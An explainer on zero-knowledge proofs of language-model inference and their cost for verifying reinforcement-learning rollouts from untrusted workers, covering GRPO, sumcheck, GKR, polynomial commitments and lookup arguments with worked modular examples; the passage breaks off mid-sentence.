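# Zero-knowledge proofs of large language model inference and the cost of proving reinforcement-learning rollouts

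## What is a zero-knowledge proof of inference, and why might reinforcement learning use one?

A zero-knowledge proof of inference is a cryptographic certificate that a particular language model, given a particular prompt, produced a particular text. Inference means running a trained model to get output from it. Whoever ran the model makes the proof, and anyone else can check it without running the model again. Only some of these proofs are strictly zero-knowledge, meaning that the checker learns nothing about the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine what the model computes.

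The usual setting is a company that sells access to a hosted model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that the customer receives only text, and cannot tell which model wrote it, whether the company rounded the weights more coarsely than it advertised, or whether it cut the answer short. The same doubts arise in reinforcement learning when an organisation trains a model on text from strangers' machines.

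### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning trains a model on text that the model itself writes. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe the loop. The trainer draws a batch of $B$ tasks, for instance mathematics problems. The policy, which is the model being trained with the weights it has at that step, writes $G$ separate answers to each task. These $B \times G$ texts are the rollouts. A reward function scores each one, say 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the trainer converts the scores into "advantages", which set how strongly and in which direction each rollout changes the weights. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the advantage of answer $g$ to task $i$ is

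$$\hat{A}_i^{(g)} = \frac{s_i^{(g)} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i + \epsilon}$$

where $s_i^{(g)}$ is the answer's score, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that task, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the tokens of the right answers (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes) more likely, and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers get the same score, every advantage is zero, and the trainer has paid for 16 rollouts that teach the model nothing. After the update the new weights go back to the machines that generate text, and the loop starts again.

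Generation usually takes up most of a training step. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% when the trainer waits for all rollouts to finish. Their own measurements were lower, at 49% with fairly short answers and 58% with long ones. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65 to 72%.

Generating rollouts is also the easiest part of reinforcement learning to hand to other people. A machine that generates rollouts (an inference worker) needs the current weights and a task, and it never has to exchange data with other workers. It needs much less memory than a machine that trains the model. Its rollouts can also arrive late, because rollouts from slightly old weights are still useful.

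In 2025, the company Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-2, a run that trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and coding tasks (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025). Anyone could contribute a machine to generate rollouts. According to the launch statement, four RTX 3090s, which are consumer graphics cards, were enough to take part. A trusted cluster updated the weights, and trusted validators checked the workers' submissions using compact fingerprints of the model's internal values.

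At each step the workers produced 16 answers to each of 256 prompts, or 4,096 rollouts. The trainer then sent them 62 GB of new weights through a chain of relay servers. This took 14 minutes on average, so the workers were always generating with weights at least two steps old. Before the run, Jaghouar and colleagues tested such delays on a much smaller model and found that rewards rose just as well with a lag of up to four steps. In the main experiments, generation used about 4.5 times as much computation as training.

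### What a dishonest worker gains

INTELLECT-2 rewarded workers for valid batches. An owner who can make acceptable-looking rollouts more cheaply therefore comes out ahead, and there are a good many ways to try. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, catalogues the ones open to companies that sell model access, and most of them carry over to rollouts:

- Run a smaller model. The example in *NanoZK* (2026) is a provider that advertises GPT-4 and runs GPT-2.
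- Run the right model with its weights quantized, meaning stored in fewer bits (4 instead of 16, for instance). Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, add that a provider can also compress the intermediate values that the model keeps in memory as it writes.
- Keep using old weights and skip the download. The distributed set-up in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) includes a check against outdated checkpoints for this reason.
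- Stop early. Long answers cost more to generate, so an owner can insert the token that marks the end of a text where the policy would have gone on.
- Send in a text that already exists, either the worker's own earlier rollout or somebody else's.
- Pick the tokens instead of sampling them. A cheap model can write the text, after which the real model reads through it once to produce whatever evidence the trainer asks for. Song calls this "laundering".
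- Pick easy tasks. Jaghouar and colleagues closed this route by computing each worker's tasks from its address, the step number and its count of submissions so far, so that a validator could recompute the choice.

Some of these do little harm. Weights that are three steps old instead of two probably make no difference, given the test of delays. Text from a different model is worse because INTELLECT-2's trainer would treat it as though the policy had written it. GRPO and related methods weight each token by the ratio of its probability under the policy being updated to its probability under the policy that generated it. The trainer computed these probabilities itself, with its own weights.

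A substituted answer also distorts the advantages of the other answers in its group. If a stronger model replaced one wrong answer in the example above with a right one, the mean score would rise, and the advantage of each of the four honest right answers would fall from 1.73 to 1.48.

INTELLECT-2 dealt with these problems by validating workers' files. When a file failed, the system discarded it, penalised the worker ("slashing", in blockchain terms) and evicted the worker from the pool.

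### From prompt to rollout

A proof of inference has to cover the computation that turns a prompt into text. Qwen2.5-32B, the main example in Solberg's paper, represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers and passes that list through 64 layers. Each layer first normalises the list, or rescales it to a standard size, then multiplies it by weight matrices to get three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. In the attention step, the layer takes the dot product of the current token's query with its own key and that of every earlier token. The softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by their sum to get positive fractions that add up to one, and the layer averages the values using those fractions. It multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the original list. The layer then normalises the list again and multiplies it by two matrices,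 which gives two lists of 27,648 numbers. It applies a non-linear function to one of them, multiplies the two together element by element, and uses a last matrix product to shrink the result back to 5,120 numbers. After the final layer, one more matrix product gives a score, called a logit, for each of the 152,064 tokens in the vocabulary. Sampling turns the logits into probabilities and draws one token. The draw uses random numbers computed from a starting value, the seed, so the same logits with the same seed always give the same token.

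A GPU can run this forward pass in two ways, called prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes all the tokens of an existing text in parallel. In decode, it writes new tokens one at a time. Ong and colleagues explain that decode is inefficient because the GPU spends its time moving weights out of memory and does little arithmetic with them. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) put the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of decode for the same mathematical operations.

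A worker must generate a rollout token by token, but a checker can recover the logits at every position with a single prefill over the finished text. Solberg's prover also relies on this. It proves one pass over the prompt and answer together, plus the sampling decisions, instead of thousands of separate decodes.

### The claim and its proof

The claim that a worker would have to prove about each rollout is

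$$y = F(W, x, r)$$

Here $W$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the prompt, $r$ for the sampling seed and $y$ for the text. $F$ consists of the forward passes, the sampling and the rule for when to stop. It must include the stopping rule because otherwise, as Solberg notes, every beginning of a valid answer would also count as valid, and a worker could cut answers short at will.

Sampling gives many tokens some chance at each position, so without the seed $r$ in this equation, a worker could choose the text it liked from a vast number of possible outputs. Once $r$ is fixed, only one text is correct. Reinforcement learning can't avoid the need for a seed by always taking the most likely token, because the $G$ answers to a task would then be identical and every advantage would be zero. Each rollout therefore needs its own seed, and the worker must not choose it. In Sable, the prover computes $r$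 by hashing a random number from the customer together with the prompt, the decoding settings and an identifier of the weights.

Inference on a GPU is not strictly a function $F$, because the same input can produce different outputs. Computers round after each floating-point addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and the order in which a GPU adds depends on what else it is processing. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same software, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different texts. Solberg avoids this by using an integer model, a version of the network in which integer arithmetic fixes every rounding step. The proof then applies to the integer model, which behaves a little differently from the original.

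Cryptographers call the party that makes a proof the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. For rollouts, the worker is the prover and the trainer is the verifier. The terms below recur in every system.

A *weight commitment* is a short value that fixes $W$ without listing it, such as a cryptographic hash of all the weights. Changing a single weight changes the value, and nobody can feasibly find a second set of weights that gives the same one. In INTELLECT-2, the trainer similarly published a SHA-256 checksum with each new set of weights so that workers could recognise a corrupted download. A weight commitment also identifies the weights, but in a form that later proofs can refer to. The policy changes at every step, so the trainer would need a new commitment each time.

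*Soundness* means that a prover with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim past the check, however it cheats. For the interactive protocol underlying Sable, Solberg calculates a soundness error of $2^{-103}$, or about one in $10^{31}$. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim passes.

*Zero knowledge* means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

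A proof is *succinct* if it is much smaller than the computation it covers and much faster to check.

None of these properties concerns how the worker spent its time. Song makes this point about FlashProve-Next, where the provider shows that it holds a valid record of the computation, whichever GPU produced it. A worker that obtained the one correct text by any means and then proved it correct would not have harmed the trainer.

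### Correctness, cheap checking and secrecy

People tend to confuse three benefits under the label "ZK". Soundness gives assurance that the text is correct, succinctness makes checking take little computation, and only zero knowledge keeps the weights secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the confusion to cryptocurrency, where a "zkRollup" (unrelated to rollouts in reinforcement learning) compresses the checking of many payments into one short proof. The payments are public, so these systems use succinctness but don't use zero knowledge.

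Proofs of inference also differ in which properties they have. Song designed FlashProve-Next for companies with closed models, so it has to hide the weights, the number of layers and any hidden prompts. Sable hides nothing. Each of its proofs exposes a random sample of the encoded weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights. Sable is also only moderately succinct. Its proof for a 4,096-token sequence is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. It does provide full soundness, which may be the only property anyone wants when a model's weights are public.

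An open reinforcement-learning run closely resembles that case. When a company sells access to a closed model, the prover has a secret that the verifier must not learn. In INTELLECT-2, the trainer made the weights and sent all 62 GB to every worker, so neither side had anything to hide from the other. Zero knowledge would be useful if a third party, such as an auditor, had to check rollouts from a model whose weights were otherwise confidential. It would not help a company that wants to use strangers' machines without showing them its model, because the prover needs the unencrypted weights to make the proof.

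Easy verification is also a weaker reason to use a proof when the verifier is the trainer, who has a copy of the weights. A customer of a closed model can't rerun it, but the trainer can run the policy over a submitted rollout in a single prefill and compare the results. A proof therefore has to offer some advantage over this check.

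## How is a matrix product proved without repeating it?

Most of the arithmetic in a forward pass is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in the standard way takes about $n^3$ multiplications, although each matrix holds only $n^2$ numbers. Once the prover has the product, it can convince a verifier that the product is right with extra work that grows only as $n^2$. The proof works by turning each matrix into a polynomial and comparing polynomials at random points.

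### Finite fields

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is a prime, with every sum or product replaced by its remainder after division by $p$. Modulo 97, for example, $60 + 50 = 13$ and $10 \times 10 = 3$. Negative numbers wrap round, so $-1$ equals 96. Division also works, so one half is 49, because $2 \times 49 = 98 = 1$.

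Field arithmetic never rounds, so a sum is the same in any order, unlike a floating-point sum on a GPU. The verifier can also pick a field element uniformly at random. The protocols below all depend on the fact that a non-zero polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ roots, just as with ordinary numbers. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ therefore agree at no more than $d$ points.

The numbers 50 and 147 are equal modulo 97, so a prover could claim that an entry of a matrix product is 147 when it is 50 and pass every check. The designer must therefore pick a prime larger than any number that can come up. Solberg uses the prime $2^{31} - 2^{24} + 1$, a little over 2 billion, and keeps the sums in Sable's weight products below $2^{29}$.

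### From a table to a polynomial

Take a table with two entries, $a$ and $b$. The straight line $f(r) = (1-r)a + rb$ equals $a$ at $r = 0$ and $b$ at $r = 1$, but it also has a value at $r = 2$, at $r = 3$ and at every other field element. This line is the *multilinear extension* of the table. A $2 \times 2$ matrix $M$ needs two variables, one for the row and one for the column:

$$\tilde{M}(r,s) = (1-r)(1-s)M_{00} + (1-r)s\,M_{01} + r(1-s)M_{10} + rs\,M_{11}$$

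The extension of a larger matrix has one variable for each bit of its row and column numbers, written in binary. A $1{,}024 \times 1{,}024$ matrix has ten-bit row and column numbers, so its extension has 20 variables. "Multilinear" means that no variable has an exponent above 1. Exactly one multilinear polynomial matches a given table.

Changing a single entry of the table changes the polynomial almost everywhere. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of total degree $m$ agree on at most a fraction $m/|\mathbb{F}|$ of all points, where $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the number of elements in the field. In a field with $2^{61}-1$ elements, the extensions of two different $1{,}024 \times 1{,}024$ matrices agree on less than one point in $10^{17}$. A verifier who compares them at one random point will almost certainly notice a difference.

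Folding evaluates an extension one variable at a time. For the first variable, it replaces each pair of table entries $a, b$ with $(1-r)a + rb$, which halves the table. It then does the same for each remaining variable until a single number is left. In total, folding takes about one multiplication per entry of the original table.

### Sumcheck

The central tool is an interactive protocol called sumcheck, devised by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. The prover claims that a polynomial $g$ in $v$ variables adds up to $H$ over all combinations of zeros and ones:

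$$H = \sum_{b_1 \in \{0,1\}} \cdots \sum_{b_v \in \{0,1\}} g(b_1, \ldots, b_v)$$

Checking this directly would mean adding $2^v$ terms. Sumcheck takes $v$ rounds instead:

1. The prover leaves the first variable free, sums over all the others and sends the resulting one-variable polynomial $g_1(X)$.
2. The verifier checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = H$ and that the degree of $g_1$ is no higher than it should be.
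3. The verifier picks a random field element $t_1$, called a challenge, and sends it to the prover. The prover now has to show that the sum over the remaining variables, with the first one fixed at $t_1$, equals $g_1(t_1)$.
4. They treat the second variable in the same way. The prover sends $g_2(X)$, the verifier checks that $g_2(0) + g_2(1) = g_1(t_1)$ and picks $t_2$, and so on.
5. After $v$ rounds every variable has a random value. The verifier evaluates $g(t_1, \ldots, t_v)$ once and compares it with $g_v(t_v)$.

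Suppose that $H$ is false. The true $g_1$ would fail the addition check, so the prover has to send some other polynomial. If the degree is $d$, the false polynomial and the true one agree at no more than $d$ points, so the random $t_1$ hits a point where they differ with probability at least $1 - d/|\mathbb{F}|$. The value $g_1(t_1)$ is then false as well, and the prover has to defend a new false claim with one variable fewer. This goes on until the verifier evaluates $g$ itself. The prover gets away with the lie only if one of the challenges happens to hit a point of agreement, and over $v$ rounds the chance of that is at most

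$$\frac{v\,d}{|\mathbb{F}|}$$

MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) prove this bound. They also give an example modulo 7 in which a cheating prover passes the check in every round and fails only at the last evaluation, so the verifier can't skip that evaluation. The prover must also send $g_1$ before learning $t_1$, because otherwise it could choose a false $g_1$ with the correct value at $t_1$.

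### The matrix-product protocol

Each entry of $C = AB$ is a sum, $C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik}B_{kj}$. The same formula holds for the extensions:

$$\tilde{C}(r,s) = \sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^{\log_2 n}} \tilde{A}(r,x)\,\tilde{B}(x,s)$$

Here $r$ and $s$ are lists of $\log_2 n$ field elements each. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) proves the identity. If $r$ and $s$ consist of zeros and ones, the identity is the definition of the matrix product. Both sides are multilinear in $r$ and $s$, and only one multilinear polynomial matches the table $C$, so the two sides also agree for all other values of $r$ and $s$.

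To prove a product, the prover sends $C$. The verifier picks $r$ and $s$ at random and evaluates $\tilde{C}(r,s)$, then the two run sumcheck on the right-hand side. There are $\log_2 n$ rounds, and the round polynomials have degree 2 because each bit of $x$ appears once in $\tilde{A}$ and once in $\tilde{B}$. For $n = 1{,}024$, the prover sends ten polynomials, each specified by three numbers. At the end, the verifier needs one value of $\tilde{A}$ and one of $\tilde{B}$.

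The prover starts by folding the rows of $A$ at $r$, which reduces $n^2$ numbers to a list of $n$, and the columns of $B$ at $s$. This takes about $2n^2$ multiplications. Sumcheck then runs over $n$ products in the first round, $n/2$ in the second and so on, which adds only a small multiple of $n$. Thaler timed a single-threaded implementation:

| Matrix size | Multiplying | Extra work for the prover | Verifier's work |
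|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 2.17 s | 0.03 s | 0.67 s |
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 18.23 s | 0.13 s | 2.89 s |

Doubling $n$ made the multiplication take 8.4 times as long and the prover's extra work 4.3 times as long, close to the expected factors of 8 and 4. On a CPU, the extra work was about 1% of a plain multiplication. It would be a larger share on a GPU, which has special circuits for matrix products but none for field arithmetic.

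When $m$ tokens pass through a language model's matrix with $k$ inputs and $n$ outputs, the multiplication takes $mkn$ steps and the folding takes $mk + kn$. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, has matrices of $5{,}120 \times 27{,}648$ weights. For 4,096 tokens, multiplying by one of them takes about 580 billion steps, while folding takes about 163 million, roughly 3,600 times fewer. For a single token, both take about 142 million steps, so the prover gains nothing. The overhead is low only when one proof covers many tokens, which is another reason to prove a finished text in one pass rather than token by token.

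### An example modulo 97

Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}, \quad C = AB = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose the verifier picks $r = 3$ and $s = 5$. It evaluates the extension of $C$ with the formula for $2 \times 2$ matrices:

$$\tilde{C}(3,5) = 8\cdot 19 - 10\cdot 22 - 12\cdot 43 + 15\cdot 50 = 166 = 69$$

The prover folds the rows of $A$ at 3, which gives $-2\cdot(1,2) + 3\cdot(3,4) = (7,8)$, or $7 + x$ as a polynomial. Folding the columns of $B$ at 5 gives $-4\cdot(5,7) + 5\cdot(6,8) = (10,12)$, or $10 + 2x$. There is only one round, and in it the prover sends

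$$g(x) = (7+x)(10+2x) = 70 + 24x + 2x^2$$

The verifier finds $g(0) = 70$ and $g(1) = 96$, which add up to $166 = 69$ as they should. It then picks the challenge 4 and gets $g(4) = 198 = 4$. Finally, it evaluates the matrices and gets $\tilde{A}(3,4) = 11$ and $\tilde{B}(4,5) = 18$. Their product is $11 \cdot 18 = 198 = 4$, which matches $g(4)$, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the prover sends a false $C$ with 51 in place of 50. The verifier gets $\tilde{C}(3,5) = 181 = 84$. The true $g$ has values at 0 and 1 that add up to 69, so a prover who sent it would fail immediately. The prover could instead add $15x$ and send $70 + 39x + 2x^2$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 70 and $111 = 14$, which add up to 84, so the check passes. But at the challenge 4, this polynomial gives $258 = 64$ while the matrices give 4, so the verifier rejects.

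This forgery would have worked only if the challenge were 0. A better forgery could have matched the true polynomial at two of the 97 possible challenges. The false $C$ would also have gone undetected if $r$ or $s$ were 0, because its extension would then have the same value as that of the true product. Together, these risks give a false product at most a $4/97$ chance of being accepted, or about 4%. For $1{,}024 \times 1{,}024$ matrices in a field of $2^{61}-1$ elements, the same calculation gives $40/2^{61}$, about 2 in $10^{17}$.

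### Chaining layers backwards

Freivalds' algorithm is an older and simpler way to check that $AB = C$ for $n \times n$ matrices. The verifier picks a random vector $z$ and compares $A(Bz)$ with $Cz$, which takes about $3n^2$ multiplications and no extra work from the prover. Few methods are more efficient for a single product, but the verifier must have all three matrices, and most matrices in a neural network are intermediate results. With 4,096 tokens, one intermediate matrix in Qwen2.5-32B can hold 113 million numbers, and the model has 64 layers.

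Thaler's protocol doesn't require the prover to send the intermediate matrices. It ends with one claimed value of $\tilde{A}$, and if $A$ was the output of an earlier layer, the prover can prove that value by running the protocol again on that layer. Thaler's example is raising an $n \times n$ matrix to the power $2^k$ by repeated squaring. With Freivalds' check, the prover has to send about $kn^2$ numbers, while with sumcheck it sends the final matrix and a small multiple of $k \log n$ other numbers.

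In the GKR protocol, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum had already applied this idea to any computation made of layers of additions and multiplications. The prover states the output. Working back from there, sumcheck reduces a claim about one point of each layer's extension to a claim about the layer that feeds it, until only a claim about the input remains, which the verifier can check without the prover's help.

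MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026) compares this with a naive method in which the verifier asks for the two inputs of the output gate, picks one at random and repeats the process back through the circuit. If only one input is wrong each time, the verifier catches the error only by picking the wrong input in every layer, which happens about once in a million tries over 20 layers. In GKR, the verifier instead asks for the value of the extension at a random point. That value depends on every gate in the layer, so a single wrong gate almost always changes it.

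Each addition or multiplication has two inputs, so one claim about a layer turns into two about the layer before. If the number of claims doubled at every layer, there would be over a million after 20 layers. To prevent this, the verifier uses the same challenges for both claims, so both sumchecks end at the same two points. According to MIT, the proof for about a million gates in 20 layers is a few kilobytes.

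*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies GKR block by block to a transformer modified so that its main path contains only polynomials. It treats the normalisation factors as public inputs and doesn't prove them. Provers handle the softmax and rounding steps of an ordinary transformer, which are not polynomials, with lookup arguments (proofs that values appear in a fixed table). In Sable, too, the claims run backwards from the output to the first layer. Solberg's prover goes through the model twice and recomputes intermediate values as needed, so it never has to hold more than one layer's values in memory.

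The favourable scaling also holds when matrix operations are chained. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for networks built from $M$ operations on $n \times n$ matrices. Proving time grows as $Mn^2$, and proof size only as $\log(Mn)$.

### Settling the claims about the weights

Every product with a weight matrix leaves a claim of the form $\tilde{W}(u) = v$ to check, where $u$ is a random point. A verifier without the weights can't check this claim. A SHA-256 checksum of the weights wouldn't help, because checking a value against it would require the whole file.

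A polynomial commitment, as described in *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), solves this problem. The prover first turns the table $W$ into a short commitment. Later, for any point $u$, it can return a value $v$ with a proof, called an opening, that the committed table has the value $v$ at $u$. The commitment can also be hiding, so that neither it nor the openings reveal anything else about the weights. The prover must commit before anyone knows $u$, or it could make up a table that has the value it wants at $u$.

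A trainer that has the weights could evaluate $\tilde{W}(u)$ itself instead of relying on openings for them. This takes about one multiplication per weight, roughly as many as the model needs to process one token, so it adds little to the work of a rollout of several thousand tokens. A system like Sable would still need commitments, because its prover also commits to intermediate values that the trainer doesn't have.

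### Removing the interaction

In the protocol described so far, the verifier answers each message with a random number, called a challenge. Solberg reports that a Sable proof uses about a million challenges. If each one took a network round trip of 50 milliseconds, the exchange would last about 14 hours.

The Fiat–Shamir transform gets rid of the exchange. The prover computes each challenge itself by hashing everything that came before it, and the verifier recomputes the hashes afterwards. Liang and colleagues include the statement, the weight commitments and all earlier messages and challenges:

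$$t_j = \mathrm{Hash}(\text{statement}, \text{commitments}, m_1, t_1, \ldots, m_j)$$

where $m_j$ is the prover's latest message. Changing the message changes the challenge unpredictably, so a cheater can't fit a message to a challenge it already knows. If the designer left a message out of the hash, a cheater could do exactly that.

Without a live verifier, a cheater can also retry in private. In the example modulo 97, where each attempt has a 4% chance of success, about 25 attempts would typically be enough. According to Solberg, a cheater who computes $Q$ hashes succeeds with probability at most $Q$ times the interactive protocol's soundness error. With Sable's error of $2^{-103}$, a cheater who computes $2^{60}$ hashes has at most about a one in 9 trillion chance of success.

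Errors this small need a very large field. In *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic*, Thaler calls for challenges from a field of at least $2^{128}$ elements, far more than a field defined by a 31-bit prime has. Designers who want small numbers for speed therefore use an extension field, whose elements are short lists of small-field numbers with their own rule for multiplication. The model's numbers stay in the small field. Sable uses lists of four for sumcheck challenges, which gives about $2^{124}$ possibilities, and lists of eight for the commitment. Thaler estimates that multiplying two lists of four takes 9 to 16 times as much work as multiplying two small-field numbers.

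Cryptographers have proved Fiat–Shamir secure only on the assumption that the hash function behaves like a random function. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) shows that this assumption can fail for a widely used type of GKR-based proof. For any hash function, it constructs a computation for which a prover can get a false output accepted. The attack needs a computation written for the purpose. With rollouts, the trainer would decide how to express the model, so a worker couldn't carry out this attack as it stands, but the result weakens the general guarantee.

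### Elliptic curves or hashes

Thaler (2025) explains in *Sum-check Is All You Need* that a prover spends most of its time committing to data and proving that the data are well-formed. The choice of commitment scheme therefore affects both the prover's speed and the proof's size.

One family of commitment schemes uses elliptic curves. Points on such a curve can be added together and easily multiplied by a number, but recovering that number from the result is infeasible. To commit to a table, the prover multiplies fixed public points by the entries and adds up the results. This keeps proofs small. Sun and colleagues use a curve-based scheme called Hyrax, and their proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters are under 200 kB.

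Liang and colleagues use a version of another scheme, KZG, in which an opening for a table of $2^m$ entries takes $32 + 48m$ bytes. For a $5{,}120 \times 27{,}648$ weight matrix, padded to $2^{28}$ entries, an opening takes 1,376 bytes. But KZG requires a trusted setup, in which somebody chooses secret numbers, publishes curve points computed from them and then erases the secrets, because anyone who kept them could forge openings. For a table of this size, the published points would take about 26 GB. Inner-product schemes avoid the setup and have openings of 1.5 to 3 KB, but the cryptography firm zkSecurity notes that the verifier's work grows in proportion to the table's size.

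The disadvantage of curves is slow arithmetic. They typically require a field of about 256 bits, and a processor handles each 256-bit number as eight 32-bit words. Multiplying two such numbers by the schoolbook method takes 64 word multiplications, not counting reduction modulo the prime, and adding two curve points takes several of these 256-bit multiplications.

The other family uses only hash functions. The prover treats the table as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at more points than there are coefficients (twice as many in Sable). The resulting list of values is a Reed–Solomon encoding of the table, so two different tables give lists that differ in many places. The prover hashes the list in a Merkle tree, where each hash covers the two below it, so the top hash fixes the whole list. For an opening, the prover folds the list with the verifier's challenges until a single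 value remains. The verifier checks at random positions that the folding was done correctly.

*SoK* (Skatharoudis, 2026), a survey of these schemes, lists their advantages: they need no trusted setup, rely only on the hash function, probably withstand quantum computers, and work with small numbers. Many designers have switched. *The Small-Field Turn in Succinct Proofs* (Skatharoudis, 2026) traces the move over about five years from 256-bit fields to 64-bit and 31-bit primes. The larger fields needed for challenges offset some of the gain, but 9 to 16 small multiplications still take less computation than 64.

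Thaler notes that curve commitments can still be faster if the committed values are small and the hash function is one of the slow ones designed to be easy to prove. Quantized weights are small, but Sable uses BLAKE3, a fast conventional hash.

In late 2025, researchers disproved the strongest of the conjectures that nearly all deployed hash-based systems had used to decide how many positions to inspect. Skatharoudis considers the practical effect modest, and Solberg's error calculation uses only proven bounds.

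Hash-based proofs are large because each inspection adds values and a path of hashes to the proof. Their size depends a good deal on the design. Proofs from FlashProve, a hash-based system from Anthropic, are about 18.8 MB, compared with 134.8 MiB for Sable's, and also hide the weights. With one proof for each of the 4,096 rollouts in an INTELLECT-2 step, a trainer would receive about 540 GiB at Sable's size, 77 GB at FlashProve's, and less than 1 GB at the size of zkLLM's curve-based proofs.

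## How are softmax, normalisation and rounding proved?

Matrix products need only polynomials of degree 2, but exponentials, square roots and rounding have no such low-degree formula. A polynomial that matches an arbitrary function at all 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs can have degree 65,535, and the prover's messages in sumcheck grow with the degree. Provers therefore commit to the results of these operations and prove that each entry is correct.

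This makes a small part of ordinary inference take a lot of work to prove. Qwen2.5-32B does about 32 billion multiplications with its weights for each token. Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens contains about 26 million lookups per token, which check the steps that aren't polynomials. That is more than a thousand multiplications per lookup, but sumcheck proves the multiplications without repeating them, while the prover has to process every lookup. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) notes that functions like softmax often account for most of the work of a proof unless the designer treats them specially. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) gave them special treatment for GPT-2, and lookups still took 12.1 of the 21.8 seconds of proving.

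### Supplying the answer and checking it

Some earlier provers imitated division and exponentials with long chains of additions and multiplications. According to Qu and colleagues, one system needed thousands of constraints for each. It is usually much easier to check an answer than to compute it, so newer provers put the answer into the proof as "advice" and prove only that it fits. For example, $y$ is the square root of $x$, rounded to the nearest integer, exactly when

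$$(2y-1)^2 \le 4x < (2y+1)^2$$

For $x = 50$ and $y = 7$, this becomes $169 \le 200 < 225$, which is true. With $y = 8$ it fails because $225$ is more than $200$. A similar pair of inequalities checks a division.

Inequalities have no direct meaning in a finite field. For example, $-1$ and $96$ are the same number modulo 97. To show that $a \le b$, the prover shows that $b - a$ appears in a list such as 0, 1, 2, …, 65,535. This is called a range check, and it is one use of a lookup argument.

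### Lookup arguments

A lookup argument proves that every value in a long list appears in a fixed table. The table can hold a range of numbers or the input-output pairs of a function. The verifier must know the table independently of the prover, who could otherwise substitute a different function.

Most of the systems here use LogUp, a method by Ulrich Haböck that compares two sums of fractions. Let $a_1, \ldots, a_N$ be the values to look up, $T$ the table and $m(v)$ the number of times that the table entry $v$ occurs among them. Then

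$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{Z - a_i} = \sum_{v \in T} \frac{m(v)}{Z - v}$$

If every $a_i$ is in the table, collecting equal fractions on the left gives the right-hand side. A value outside the table leaves a fraction on the left with no match on the right. The verifier tests the equation at one random $Z$.

Take a table of four entries for the function $10e^{-x}$, rounded to integers, with arithmetic modulo 97. Each entry is a pair $(x, y)$, which the verifier turns into a single number $x + \beta y$ using another random challenge $\beta$. With $\beta = 7$ and $Z = 20$, the table is:

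| $x$ | $y$ | $v = x + 7y$ | $1/(20 - v)$ | Number of lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 70 | 64 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 29 | 43 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 53 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 0 |

The last column is for a computation that used the function four times, with inputs 0, 1, 2 and 2. The left-hand sum is $64 + 43 + 53 + 53 = 213 = 19$. The right-hand sum is $64 + 43 + 2 \cdot 53 = 213 = 19$, so the verifier accepts.

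Suppose the prover claims that $x = 1$ gives 9 instead of 4. The false pair becomes $1 + 63 = 64$, and its fraction is $1/(20-64) = 11$. The left-hand sum is $64 + 11 + 53 + 53 = 181 = 84$. The remaining three lookups contribute $170 = 73$ on the right, so the sums differ and the verifier rejects. A prover that knew $\beta$ and $Z$ in advance could have passed the check by claiming 90 lookups of the last entry, because $90 \cdot 40 = 11$ and $73 + 11 = 84$. The prover must therefore commit to the values and the counts before the verifier picks the challenges.

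The prover still has to show that it added up the fractions correctly, which zkLLM does with a protocol called tlookup. After the challenge, the prover commits to the reciprocals on both sides. The prover then uses sumcheck to show that each reciprocal times its denominator is 1 and that the two totals agree. The work grows in proportion to the number of lookups, and a GPU can compute all the reciprocals in parallel. Sun and colleagues designed tlookup for parallel computation because earlier lookup arguments had to go through their entries in sequence.

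Sable's prover adds the fractions in pairs, using $\frac{a}{b} + \frac{c}{d} = \frac{ad + cb}{bd}$, and repeats this on the results until one fraction is left. These steps use only additions and multiplications, so GKR can prove them without the prover committing to the reciprocals.

### Rounding after a matrix product

A dot product of 8-bit integers is much larger than 8 bits, so an integer model has to scale it down and round it before the next layer. Say it divides the sum $s$ by $2^k$ and rounds to the nearest integer $c$. The prover commits to $c$ and uses a range check to show that

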